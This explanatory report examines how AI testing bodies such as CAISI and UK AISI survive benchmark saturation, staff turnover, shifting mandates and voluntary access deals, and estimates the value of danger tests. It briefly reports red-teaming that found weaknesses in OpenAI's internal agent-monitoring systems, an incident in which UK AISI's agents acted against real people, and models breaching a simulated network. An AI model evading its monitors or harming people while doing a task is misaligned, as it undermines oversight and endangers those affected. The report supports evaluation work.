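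The scale also needs a supply of unsaturated tests. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, after adjustments. A model that gets nearly everything right on all but three benchmarks can't have an ECI score. So a linking scale keeps old results useful, but it doesn't remove the cost of building new tests.

A single score also can't describe a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at using websites, and that model's score will depend partly on which tests it took. Epoch AI publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering, which helps with those two subjects. A general score still can't rule out a specific danger, such as help with a biological weapon.

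*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses the scale to forecast capabilities and look for sudden accelerations in progress. Both require many years of comparable results, so the agency has to run older models on each new test before developers withdraw those models. Models that anyone can download are good connecting models because the agency can keep its own copies.

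### Statistical methods

The methods for analysing scores last longest because they don't depend on the test's questions. Abbas and colleagues, for example, recommend comparing two models question by question. Suppose model A gets 320 of 400 questions right and model B gets 304, a difference of four percentage points. If we treat the two scores as unrelated, the margin of error on that difference is 5.7 points either way, so we can't tell which model is better.

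But both models answered the same questions. Suppose they were both right on 292 and both wrong on 68, while model A alone was right on 28 and model B alone on 12. Only those 40 disagreements affect the comparison, and the margin of error falls to about 3.1 points, which is smaller than model A's four-point lead. The agency can make this comparison without writing another question or running another test, as long as it saved the individual answers.

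Other methods help a tester decide how many times to repeat a question. Abbas and colleagues run 100 questions ten times each and measure how much a model's answers to the same question vary. Repeats are worthwhile until the remaining effect of this variation is small compared with the variation between questions. UK AISI has released optstop, a tool that keeps running a test where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough.

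The software for these calculations needs upkeep like any other software, and small tests limit what the calculations can show. On the corrected CORE-Bench, agents scoring 97.4% and 94.9% differ by one task out of 39, so one run of each isn't enough to tell which is better.

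## Whether staff, access agreements and mandates last

A testing body can outlast its benchmarks, as people who accept that tests expire often point out. After every benchmark the body built has saturated, the government that pays for it may still have experts, agreements with AI companies, a legal role and a good reputation. But it can lose any of these too, and CAISI has had trouble with all four in its short history.

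### CAISI from 2023 to December 2026

CAISI began in 2023, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST in the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and IFP says the new mandate focused more on national security and foreign AI. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre, none of which contained the word "safety". They included helping the American economy adopt AI and tracking competition with China.

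CAISI's work changed less than its description did. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published that July, cites two sources who said the centre was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden.

Its leadership was much less stable. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as director, then replaced Burns with Chris Fall within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department selected Fall while Burns was still going through the hiring process. Transformer reports that the White House stepped in, partly out of hostility towards Anthropic. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told the news site Axios that the appointment had always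 been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). NIST's director became acting head, and the department expected to announce a permanent head within weeks, but there was still none in November.

In June the administration also told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describes this as a pause while the government carried out a new executive order on AI security. CAISI could still test models and share the results with other agencies. The halt wasn't complete, because about five weeks later CAISI released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model anyone can download.

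In October the centre got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects at NASA. The same month, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and work under its science and cybersecurity directors. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

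On 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, said that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. It relied on two former government officials who declined to be named, and the White House didn't answer specific questions. The centre formally remained part of the Commerce Department, so who directs the staff changed without any public change to the law or the organisation chart.

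CAISI's regular funding was steadier than any of this. Congress gave it $10 million in each of three fiscal years. A $10 million government loan, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, had raised the total to about $15 million a year. ABC News put the centre's funding in November at $10 million a year, so unless something has replaced the loan, it now has about a third less to spend.

### UK AISI over the same period

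The British institute has changed its name too. It started as a government taskforce in 2023, became the AI Safety Institute that November, and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025.

CAISI and UK AISI differ most in funding. ABC News puts CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of the British budget, which implies about $80 million. Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times CAISI's full $15 million, or just under $90 million. It also says UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, so UK AISI has at most about twice as much money per person. IFP calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending on its institute as a share of the government budget.

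UK AISI's access to models has also led to more published findings than CAISI's. According to Transformer, the safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. That comparison may be unfair to CAISI, which can test models in classified settings and may report its findings privately.

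Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can order a company to do anything, so each depends on other officials wanting its results. Britain's NCSC responded to UK AISI's Zero Energy hacking results the same day. In the US, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government restricted Mythos and Fable, but Transformer found little sign that the test affected the decision, which presidential advisers and cabinet members argued out among themselves.

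### Staff can leave

AI companies pay more than governments do. In its budget for CAISI, IFP assumes a salary at the top of the ordinary 2025 federal scale for Washington, but says senior researchers would need more, which special hiring rules allow. White House science director Michael Kratsios says evaluation experts could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wants to recruit them for "tours of duty", which means planning for them to leave.

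ABC News reports that staff have left CAISI but doesn't say how many. But Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined as head of AI safety in April 2024 and still held the post in July 2026, after a new US president, a new name for the organization and several directors. One well-known researcher staying is weak evidence about the rest of the staff.

In a hypothetical example, an agency has a team of 40 people who have each worked there for two years. A share t of the staff leaves every year, with everyone equally likely to go, and the agency fills each vacancy at the end of the year with someone who has no experience of its work. After three years, the share of the original team left is (1 − t)³.

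| After three years | Nobody leaves | 15% leave each year | 35% leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original members remaining | 40 | 25 (61%) | 11 (27%) |
| Average experience at the agency | 5.0 years | 3.4 years | 1.9 years |
| Total experience lost to turnover | none | 32% | 62% |
| New hires needed each year | 0 | 6 | 14 |

The team still becomes more experienced at 15% annual turnover, but at 35% it is slightly less experienced than when it started, and average experience would stay at about 1.9 years however long the agency existed. If a new hire takes six months to become useful and costs $350,000 a year, an agency with 35% turnover spends about $2.5 million a year on people who are still learning, compared with about $1.1 million at 15%.

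The table assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave, which may be wrong. New people may leave soonest because they discover that they dislike government work, which would make the loss of experienced staff smaller than the table shows. But the most experienced people may also get the best offers from companies, which would make the loss larger.

Documentation saves part of what staff know. A departing engineer can leave instructions for running a test, the settings used for old results, and an explanation of why the team dropped certain tasks, so that a successor can repeat the old work. Judging a new case is harder to explain in writing. IFP points out that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to learn, for example, whether it failed because the question was faulty. People usually learn to do this by working alongside someone who already can.

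To keep the ability to run a difficult test, an agency has to train a successor before the expert leaves. Suppose only two people know how to run the test. At 35% annual turnover, the chance that both have left after three years is 53%. If the agency trains a replacement at the end of each year in which one of them leaves, the chance of losing the skill over those three years falls to 32%. Keeping three people trained lowers it to 12%. At 15% turnover, the chance is 7% with two trained people and the same replacement policy. These figures assume that people leave independently, but colleagues often leave together after a dispute or a budget cut.

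### What access agreements promise

CAISI's first agreements with AI companies date from August 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI would give the government access to major new models before and after release, according to the American National Standards Institute, a private standards body (*Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements*, 2024). The agreements were memoranda and weren't legally binding (Jackson, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024).

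The access partnerships have lasted quite well. Twenty months later, after an election and a change of name, a spokesperson said both were "ongoing", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But the parties had renegotiated the terms to fit the new administration's priorities.

The government announced three more agreements on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would allow tests before and after release, and that the agreements support testing in classified environments. Developers often reduce or remove the safeguards in the versions of their models that they give to CAISI.

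The announcement gives no end date, no minimum time for testing, and no notice period for a company that wants to withdraw. It says the parties made the agreements flexible so that they could respond quickly as AI advances. This is sensible, because an agreement that named particular models would be out of date within months. But it also makes it easier for a company to offer less next time without breaking any promise.

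The Commerce Department removed its announcement from its website within a week, and Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, could get no explanation. Deleting an announcement doesn't cancel an agreement, but it makes it harder for outsiders to notice if the agreement lapses.

The June executive order invited companies to give the government access to their models up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft had 90 days, according to Gizmodo. Thirty days is enough to run an evaluation like METR's with existing tasks, and perhaps a second round, but not to build a new test if the model is too good for the old ones. The scheme is voluntary, so companies can also give less than 30 days or no access at all.

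One CAISI agreement has clearly outlasted the centre's changes of name, though it is with a company that makes tests. The centre and Scale AI announced a research partnership in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the partnership produced its first benchmark 20 months later, after the centre had changed its name twice. The benchmark, DualChem, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI has kept the benchmark's data private and tested about 30 frontier models on it. The best models were already right about 67% of the time.

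If scores rise by two to seven points a month, as they did on the benchmarks used earlier to estimate a new test's life, the best model will reach 90% in three to 12 months. Producing the test under the agreement took longer than that. DualChem may still be useful afterwards, because it also shows whether models refuse high-risk, low-benefit questions, which so far they mostly answer.

A legal duty to give evaluators access still applies if a company appoints a less cooperative executive, although lawmakers can repeal it and officials can fail to enforce it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose AI model in order to evaluate it, and fine a company that refuses.

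CAISI has no comparable power. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's current official page, describes its agreements with developers as voluntary. A bill to establish the centre in law would strengthen voluntary collaboration, according to House Science Committee Republicans' *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a separate proposal from July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and incident reports, with requirements that depend on the developer's size. Congress has passed neither bill, so neither currently gives testers a right of access.

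A legal duty may also get testers less help than a good voluntary relationship would. A company that has to comply can limit itself to what the law lists, while one that wants the tester's help may lend its engineers and remove safeguards on request. A government would ideally have both, with the law guaranteeing a minimum if the relationship breaks down.

### Access that depends on particular people

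In 2026 METR got unusually deep access to OpenAI for three weeks. Two researchers, from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, examined how the company oversees its own AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which METR published on 22 October, describes weaknesses they found in that oversight.

Thirteen days before that report came out, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out.

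The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company has a legitimate interest in controlling secrets such as unreleased models, and an employee who shares too much with a visitor may do real harm. But an outside tester learns little if staff are afraid to talk. Both problems can arise under the same agreement if it grants "access" without specifying what individual employees may tell the tester.

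METR's report still came out after these people left, which is some evidence that access to a company can survive the loss of individuals. It is weaker evidence about the next visit, because METR had not yet published anything about how freely OpenAI's remaining staff would talk to it.

Testers can reduce the risk that one resignation or dismissal ends their work. An access agreement can name at least two contacts by job title, so that a successor takes over as contact, and list the kinds of information that staff may share without asking. It can also set out what happens when an employee and a manager disagree about whether something is covered. These terms do not make a company willing to be tested.

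### A mandate someone can move

The executive branch created CAISI and can change its tasks without asking Congress. Many of those tasks come from the administration's AI Action Plan, which, as IFP points out, recommends them but does not make them legally binding.

The June executive order shows how an institution can lose part of its mandate without being abolished. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), the order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability, and let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Gizmodo reported that some officials thought this gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. On its official page, CAISI now says it leads "unclassified" evaluations of national security risks.

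A statute would be harder to change. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to put the centre into law under a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year until 2032 and cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre can hire. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed raising the sum to $100 million and removing the cap, but withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers.

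Such a law would stop a hostile administration from closing the centre, and Transformer suggests that the added stability might attract better staff. But Congress would still have to appropriate any money the law authorised. The centre could also exist in law without being useful, because an administration could leave the director's post empty, keep the results secret or give the important tests to another agency. To prevent that, the law would have to specify who must receive the results and which of them the centre must publish.

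### Reputation

A good reputation helps a testing body recruit, get access and persuade officials. CAISI had earned a fairly good one by mid-2026. Budd called its team a trusted resource for AI companies, and OpenAI asked the government to strengthen CAISI a week before the news that CAISI had to stop publishing. Praise from a company under test is ambiguous evidence, since the company may like the tester for being competent or for being lenient.

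Published results let outsiders judge how careful an evaluation was. A researcher who doubts CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 can download the model and check the results, but nobody outside the government can check a secret assessment of an unreleased model. CAISI's old reports still count in its favour, but they describe models that companies have since replaced, and readers can't assume that the current staff would do equally careful work.

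Reporting to the White House could help or hurt the centre. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others argued that the centre would gain prominence and perhaps money. Both could be right, because the centre could gain influence inside the government and lose trust outside it. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but a testing body can lose trust just because readers can't rule that out.

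An evaluator's reputation can survive a serious mistake. UK AISI was again publishing results for OpenAI's newest models within four months of the August 2026 incident in which its agents acted against real people. Its openness about what happened probably helped, though companies may just have valued its tests enough to overlook the incident.

### A year without money

Suppose a legislature gave a testing body no money for a year and then restored its full budget. If a law had established the body, that law would still be in force. Its published reports would still be available, and so would its instructions and test records if someone had kept the computers running. These things last because they don't need anyone to work on them every week.

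An agency's staff, working access and reputation last only while someone uses them and pays for them. If that stopped, most of the staff would find other jobs, and the agency would probably keep fewer of them than the team with 35% turnover keeps after one year. The access agreements might still exist on paper, but companies would release several models without the agency's tests, and its contacts there might change jobs. People would remember the agency's good work but couldn't rely on it for current models.

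The new team could use other organizations' tests at first. But CAISI and Scale AI, which both already had staff, took 20 months from announcing a partnership to publishing a benchmark. At that pace, a one-year gap in funding could leave a government without new tests of its own for nearly three years.

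## Estimating what a test result is worth

Experienced staff and good access to models are worth paying for only if someone makes a better decision because of the results. Companies and governments already base some very important release decisions partly on evaluations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a paper on designing tests of dangerous abilities, recommends starting from the decision and working back to the test. Economists put a price on the improvement in the decision and call it the value of information. It is the expected value of the decision's outcome with the test result minus the expected value without it.

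### A worked example

Suppose a company is about to release a model, and experts think there is a 2% chance it has a dangerous capability (all figures in this example are invented). If it does, releasing it without extra safeguards will cost society $2 billion. The safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent the whole loss.

Without a test, releasing the model with no safeguards has an expected loss of 2% of $2 billion, or $40 million. Adding the safeguards costs $50 million for certain, so releasing without them is cheaper. The safeguards become worth buying when the chance of danger exceeds $50 million divided by $2 billion, or 2.5%.

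Now suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and the company adds the safeguards only if the test flags the model. The chance of a correct flag is 2% × 80%, or 1.6%, and the chance of a false one is 98% × 5%, or 4.9%. The company buys the safeguards in 6.5% of cases, so their expected cost is $3.25 million. The chance that the model is dangerous and the test misses it is 0.4%, which adds an expected loss of $8 million. The total is $11.25 million, compared with $40 million without the test, so the test is worth about $29 million.

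| Test | Dangerous models caught | Safe models wrongly flagged | Expected cost | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | $40 million | – |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | $1 million | $39 million |
| New | 80% | 5% | $11.25 million | $29 million |
| Ageing | 95% | 50% | $27.45 million | $13 million |
| Flags every model | 100% | 100% | $40 million | $0 |

A test that flags every model is worth nothing, because the result is the same whether or not the model is dangerous. The company would do best to ignore it, so the figure would be $40 million, the same as with no test.

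As long as releasing without safeguards is the cheaper choice in the absence of a test, the value of following the test is:

value = p × s × (L − C) − (1 − p) × f × C

Here p is the chance of danger, s the share of dangerous models caught, f the share of safe models wrongly flagged, L the loss and C the cost of the safeguards. If the formula gives a negative number, the test is worth nothing and the company should ignore it. A test that catches 95% of dangerous models becomes worthless when it flags about 76% of safe ones.

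These values are for one decision. If the new test stays useful for five such releases, each with its own 2% chance of danger, it is worth about $144 million in total, compared with $29 million if it expires after one. Both figures are before subtracting the cost of building and running the test.

### How a danger test loses value as it saturates

A danger test usually flags a model that passes most of its tasks. When the test is new, few models pass, and those that do deserve attention. As AI improves, more harmless models pass too, so the test wrongly flags a larger share of them. In the table above, the test moves from the "new" row to the "ageing" row and then to the last one.

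This happens because passing and failing aren't equally good evidence. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a danger test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer biology questions may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. Raising the pass mark helps only while dangerous and harmless models still get different scores.

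An ageing test can still save money as a first check. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with cheap tests and moving to more demanding ones if the results are inconclusive, saturated or worrying. In its hacking example, HonestCyberEval shows the model which part of the code contains a planted flaw, so the test is cheap to run and a failure is informative, but a success is only weak evidence of risk. CyberGym is more realistic and has many more flaws to find, but appears to cost the most of the three tests the paper compares.

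Suppose the new test in the worked example costs $2 million per model and the ageing one costs $50,000. If the company runs the ageing test first, that test clears 49% of models, which saves an average of $980,000 per model on the new test. It also clears a few dangerous models that the new test would have caught, which costs about $1.56 million on average if the two tests' errors are independent. But it clears many safe models that the new test would have wrongly flagged, which saves about $1.22 million on safeguards. After paying for the ageing test, the company comes out about $600,000 ahead per model. Once the ageing test flags every model, this saving disappears too.

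Mougan and colleagues would also count the burden on the company being tested, such as staff time, computing and access to sensitive parts of its systems. Under European Union law, a regulator can't impose a burden that clearly outweighs the benefit. But they say nobody has yet worked out how to weigh the information from an AI evaluation against its burden, so a regulator has to use its judgement.

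### The value depends on what people already believe

The same test can be worth tens of millions of dollars or nothing, depending on how likely it seems before testing that a model is dangerous. The next table gives the value of the new test, which catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones.

| Chance of danger before the test | Cheaper choice without a test | Value of the new test |
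|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Release without safeguards | $0 |
| 2% | Release without safeguards | $29 million |
| 2.5% | Both cost the same | $37 million |
| 5% | Add safeguards | $26 million |
| 20% | Add safeguards | $0 |

The test is worth most when the decision about safeguards is close. If the chance of danger before the test is 0.1%, a flag raises it to only 1.6%, which is still too low to justify the safeguards. If the chance is 20%, a model that passes still has a 5% chance of being dangerous, so the company should add the safeguards anyway.

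The size of the loss can also change which test is better. If the loss were $10 billion instead of $2 billion, the ageing test would be worth about $15 million and the new one only about $7 million. Missing a dangerous model would be so expensive that the ageing test's ability to catch 95% of them would justify a lot of false alarms.

Researchers can measure these quantities in fields where they can check the correct answers afterwards. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) studied 15 models that predict a material's band gap, which affects how well it conducts electricity. Decisions based on benchmark results alone were wrong for 20.3% of the materials. A more cautious rule, which decided 2.5% of cases immediately and sent the rest for measurement, cut wrong decisions to about 0.13%. Each measurement therefore prevented about 0.207 wrong decisions on average. If a mistake costs $1,000,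 a measurement is worth up to $207. For a dataset on toxic chemicals, the same calculation gave about $12 per measurement.

Nobody can do this for catastrophic AI capabilities, because there is no collection of models known to have caused catastrophes. The figures of 80% and 5% would have to come from expert judgement and indirect evidence. They also describe how well the test detects the real danger, which may differ from what its tasks measure. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* gives the example of a task in which a model receives faulty code and exploits the fault to get hidden information. The task only measures whether the model can exploit a vulnerability, but a tester might think it measures whether the model can discover new ones.

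### Whether new tests are worth their rising cost

People who build tests disagree about how much longer this kind of spending will make sense. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI accepts that harder tests cost more, but suspects that the benefits will keep up, because knowing what AI can do matters more as it gets more powerful. Adamczewski argues that if every other benchmark were saturated, the only one that wasn't would be extremely valuable. Greg Burnham suggests judging benchmark budgets as a percentage of AI companies' revenue, and thinks that even a test that models saturate on release is worth having.

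A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity in early 2026, was much more pessimistic. The researcher expected that if AI kept improving at the same rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in frontier models. New benchmarks would keep getting more expensive, and models might saturate them before they were finished.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. Burnham and Adamczewski are mostly asking whether people will still learn something from benchmarks about what AI can do. The METR researcher is asking whether a benchmark can show that a model *can't* do something dangerous. A benchmark that models saturate on release can work well for the first purpose, because it shows that AI can now do a certain kind of work. But it can't help a company rule out a danger, because it flags every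 model.

Even for that company, the first result may be useful if it is a surprise. Suppose the company expected its model to fail the test, but it passed. If this raised the company's estimate of the danger from 2% to 5%, the safeguards would become worth buying. But when the next model also passes, as everyone now expects, the company learns almost nothing.

People also disagree about whether test builders can keep up. Adamczewski says that MirrorCode would have gone much faster with three engineers instead of one, and guesses that AI doubles the speed of the work, while admitting that people are bad at estimating this. Burnham says that if someone spends half a day trying to get AI to do a useful task and it still fails, that task can be made into a benchmark. This is a good way to find things AI can't do, but it is less helpful for danger tests, whose builders need tasks that every dangerous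 model could do. Events since then give each side some support. METR has managed to build harder tasks, but two OpenAI models have broken into UK AISI's hardest simulated network.

Burnham's revenue yardstick works only under certain conditions. The benefits of a test can keep pace with revenue if both the danger and the cost of precautions grow with it, and if the test still separates dangerous models from safe ones. If AI becomes more important and the possible loss in the worked example doubles to $4 billion, the value of the new test rises only from about $29 million to $31 million, because the company would now add the safeguards even without a test. If the cost of the safeguards doubles as well, perhaps because delaying a more profitable product costs more, the value of the test also doubles.

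Adamczewski also weakens the optimistic case by conceding that models scoring about 50% on GPQA had much smaller effects on the economy and society than Adamczewski would have expected in 2020 from an AI that could answer such questions. A funder who assumes that a score predicts more than it does will pay too much for it.

The METR researcher suggests that independent assessors with access to a company's internal information could partly substitute for benchmarks, but says that this approach is still new. The researcher also points out that if models become dangerous, accurate tests will stop being reassuring. This corresponds to the 20% row in the table above, where even a sound test has no value for deciding on safeguards, and the money would be better spent on the safeguards.

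### Paying for an early warning

*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) gives a reason to test new capabilities while testing them is still expensive. Reasoning models do better on many tasks when the user spends more on running them, so finding out the most that a new model can do takes a large budget, perhaps millions of dollars a year. But the price of any given level of performance soon falls, by a factor of 9 to 900 per year in the data Cottier describes. An expensive test today can therefore show what many people will soon be able to afford.

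Epoch AI gives a lower estimate of five to ten times a year and warns that the fall may slow. It also warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the fall, because small models trained to imitate larger ones score higher than their general reliability warrants.

Suppose a task costs $1,000 per attempt when a model first manages it. If the price fell 900-fold a year, it would reach $10 in about eight months. At tenfold a year it would take two years, and at fivefold nearly three. Defenders can use that time only if someone has tested the model with a budget large enough to discover the capability, because a tester who allows $10 per attempt will discover it at about the same time as everyone else.

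We can estimate the value of the extra time a test result gives defenders. Suppose a new kind of attack will cause $50 million of damage a month once it is cheap, and defenders need six months to prepare. A result that lets them start four months earlier prevents $200 million of damage. If there is only a 10% chance that they will act on it, the expected benefit is $20 million. If the tester spends three of the four months building the test, defenders gain only one month and the expected benefit falls to $5 million. The defences prompted by the test may still work a year later, even if the test itself is useless by then.

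The argument is weaker when a capability is cheap from the start. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run against UK AISI's hardest network used only about $50 of computing, so defenders can't count on price to delay attackers. Any delay then has to come from safeguards or limits on who can use the model, and the test has to take place before release to give much warning.

### How investment affects detection

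*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) mathematically models how testing affects the chance of noticing that AI has become dangerous. It places all dangers on a single scale, with tests at different points along it. It assumes that tests never detect a danger above the AI's real level, so there are no false alarms. The tester's estimate of the danger is the highest level any test has detected.

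Each part of the scale has a test sensitivity, r, which is higher where the tester has invested more. If r is constant, the chance of failing to notice an AI model that is d steps past a danger threshold is:

chance of missing it = e^(−r × d)

With a sensitivity of 0.5, the tester has a 61% chance of missing a model that is one step past the threshold, but an 8% chance of missing a model that is five steps past it. A step is an amount of AI progress, not a fixed period of time.

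In the simulations by Bova and colleagues, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. Their results match sensitivities of about 2 for strong testing and 0.5 for weak testing. In some scenarios, sensitivity drops to 0.1 after level 6 because the tester has no resources to build harder tests.

| Testing past the threshold | Chance of never noticing | Average delay if noticed |
|---|---|---|
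| Strong at every level | Almost zero | 0.5 steps |
| Weak at every level | 8% | 1.5 steps |
| Strong up to level 6, then very little | 9% | Just under 0.5 steps |
| Weak up to level 6, then very little | 41% | 1.3 steps |

Weak tests at every level miss the danger about as often as strong tests that stop at level 6. The two plans also cost about the same if the cost of a test suite is proportional to its sensitivity and the range it covers. The strong tests give an earlier warning, but they depend on the threshold being in the right place. If the danger begins at level 8, the strong tests have an 82% chance of missing it under the formula, compared with 37% for the weak tests. A funder who isn't sure where the danger begins should therefore keep paying for harder tests, even if each one is less thorough.

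Bova and colleagues similarly recommend dividing a budget between tests close to what AI can do now and tests of more severe dangers. They also find that delay is expensive, because a tester who starts late has to build more in less time and knows less about how fast the danger is growing.

The model assumes that tests never raise false alarms, so adding a test can never make things worse, and a saturated test can never lose its value by flagging harmless AI systems. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms are plausible in practice. They also looked at real evaluations by METR and Apollo Research and concluded that test sensitivities would be hard to work out from the published results. A funder can use the model to compare testing plans, but not to find out whether a particular test catches 80% of dangerous AI systems.

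### The measured return on an older programme

Economists have measured the return on at least one public evaluation programme, the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST started in 1992 to test software that searches documents. It gave researchers a shared collection of documents, a set of queries, and human judgements of which documents were relevant to each query. TREC's first collection had about 750,000 documents, compared with about 12,000 in the largest popular collection before it.

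NIST hired the non-profit research institute RTI International to estimate TREC's benefits. Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, first considered asking researchers how much money TREC had saved them, but many couldn't say what they would have done without it. So they used contingent valuation, asking people directly what something is worth to them.

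The survey asked whether TREC had contributed at least a certain dollar amount to the respondent's organisation, then raised the amount after a "yes" and lowered it after a "no". A formula set the opening amount based on the number of researchers and how long they had used TREC. For a company with ten researchers who had used it for ten years, the formula gives about $9.3 million. Rowe and colleagues admit that the opening amount can influence the answers.

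Rowe and colleagues received 404 survey responses and used the 93 from people at American organisations. Up to 2009, TREC had cost about $29 million to run, and participants had spent another $1 million attending its workshops. Respondents reported benefits of $105 million, and Rowe and colleagues estimated a total of $153 million including organisations that hadn't responded. After discounting at 7% a year, the benefits were $3.35 per dollar of cost using the reported figures, or $5.07 using the larger estimate.

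People who valued TREC were probably more likely to answer the survey, especially since it went out partly through TREC's own mailing list. But even if the reported benefits were three times too high, the true benefits would still slightly exceed the costs. The estimate leaves out the benefits to people who use search engines. Respondents thought TREC was responsible for about a third of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009, but Rowe and colleagues considered this contribution too uncertain to convert into dollars.

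The study compared TREC with a world that never had a similar programme, although it says another government agency might eventually have set one up. If that had happened in 2000, we might count only the benefits reported up to 1999 but all of TREC's costs up to 2009. The ratio of benefits to costs would then fall from 3.35 to about 1.5, so TREC looks like a good investment even under this much harsher assumption.

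The ratio is still a poor guide to the return on AI danger tests. TREC's measured benefits came from making research cheaper and better, while the main benefit of a danger test is preventing harm. TREC also produced methods and collections that people could reuse for years. Of the 93 respondents, 66 had used its evaluation methods on other collections, and 44 had used its collections for tasks that TREC never studied. Shared software and methods for testing AI may bring similar benefits, but a set of hacking tasks that saturates in months probably won't.

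Even TREC became less useful to some of its users. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, said it had revitalised research on search, but that its influence on web search had declined since the early 2000s, when its collections failed to keep up with the size of those search companies used. Rowe and colleagues warned that past benefits didn't guarantee similar ones in future. For the following year, they expected benefits of $5.2 million to $7 million, at a cost of about $1.7 million.

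### What public money adds

No other organisation was doing the same work when TREC began, but AI companies already test their own models extensively. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and risks. Of the 519 evaluations it identified, 68% were internal to the developers. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some received money from developers whose models they helped to test. Most of the funding came from a small group of charities, companies and governments.

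These figures cover only what evaluators and funders disclose, so they may leave out tests that governments keep secret. They also count a quick set of questions and a month-long investigation as one evaluation each. But they show that a government can't assume that without its money a model would go untested.

In the worked example, suppose the developer already runs the new test and acts on the result. The government runs another test on every model the developer clears. It catches half of the dangerous models the developer missed and wrongly flags 5% of the remaining safe ones. The extra catches are worth $3.9 million and the extra false alarms cost about $2.3 million, so the government's test adds about $1.6 million. An analyst who credited it with the full value of testing would claim close to $29 million.

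Public testing can add much more value if the developer has little reason to act on its own results. Suppose the developer would bear only a tenth of the $2 billion loss. After a flag, the chance that the model is dangerous is about 25%, so the developer's own expected loss is about $49 million. The safeguards cost $50 million, so a developer that cares only about its own costs will release the model without them. If a government ran the same test and could require the safeguards, the public would gain the full $29 million. If the government could neither require the safeguards nor persuade the developer to use them, its test would not change the decision.

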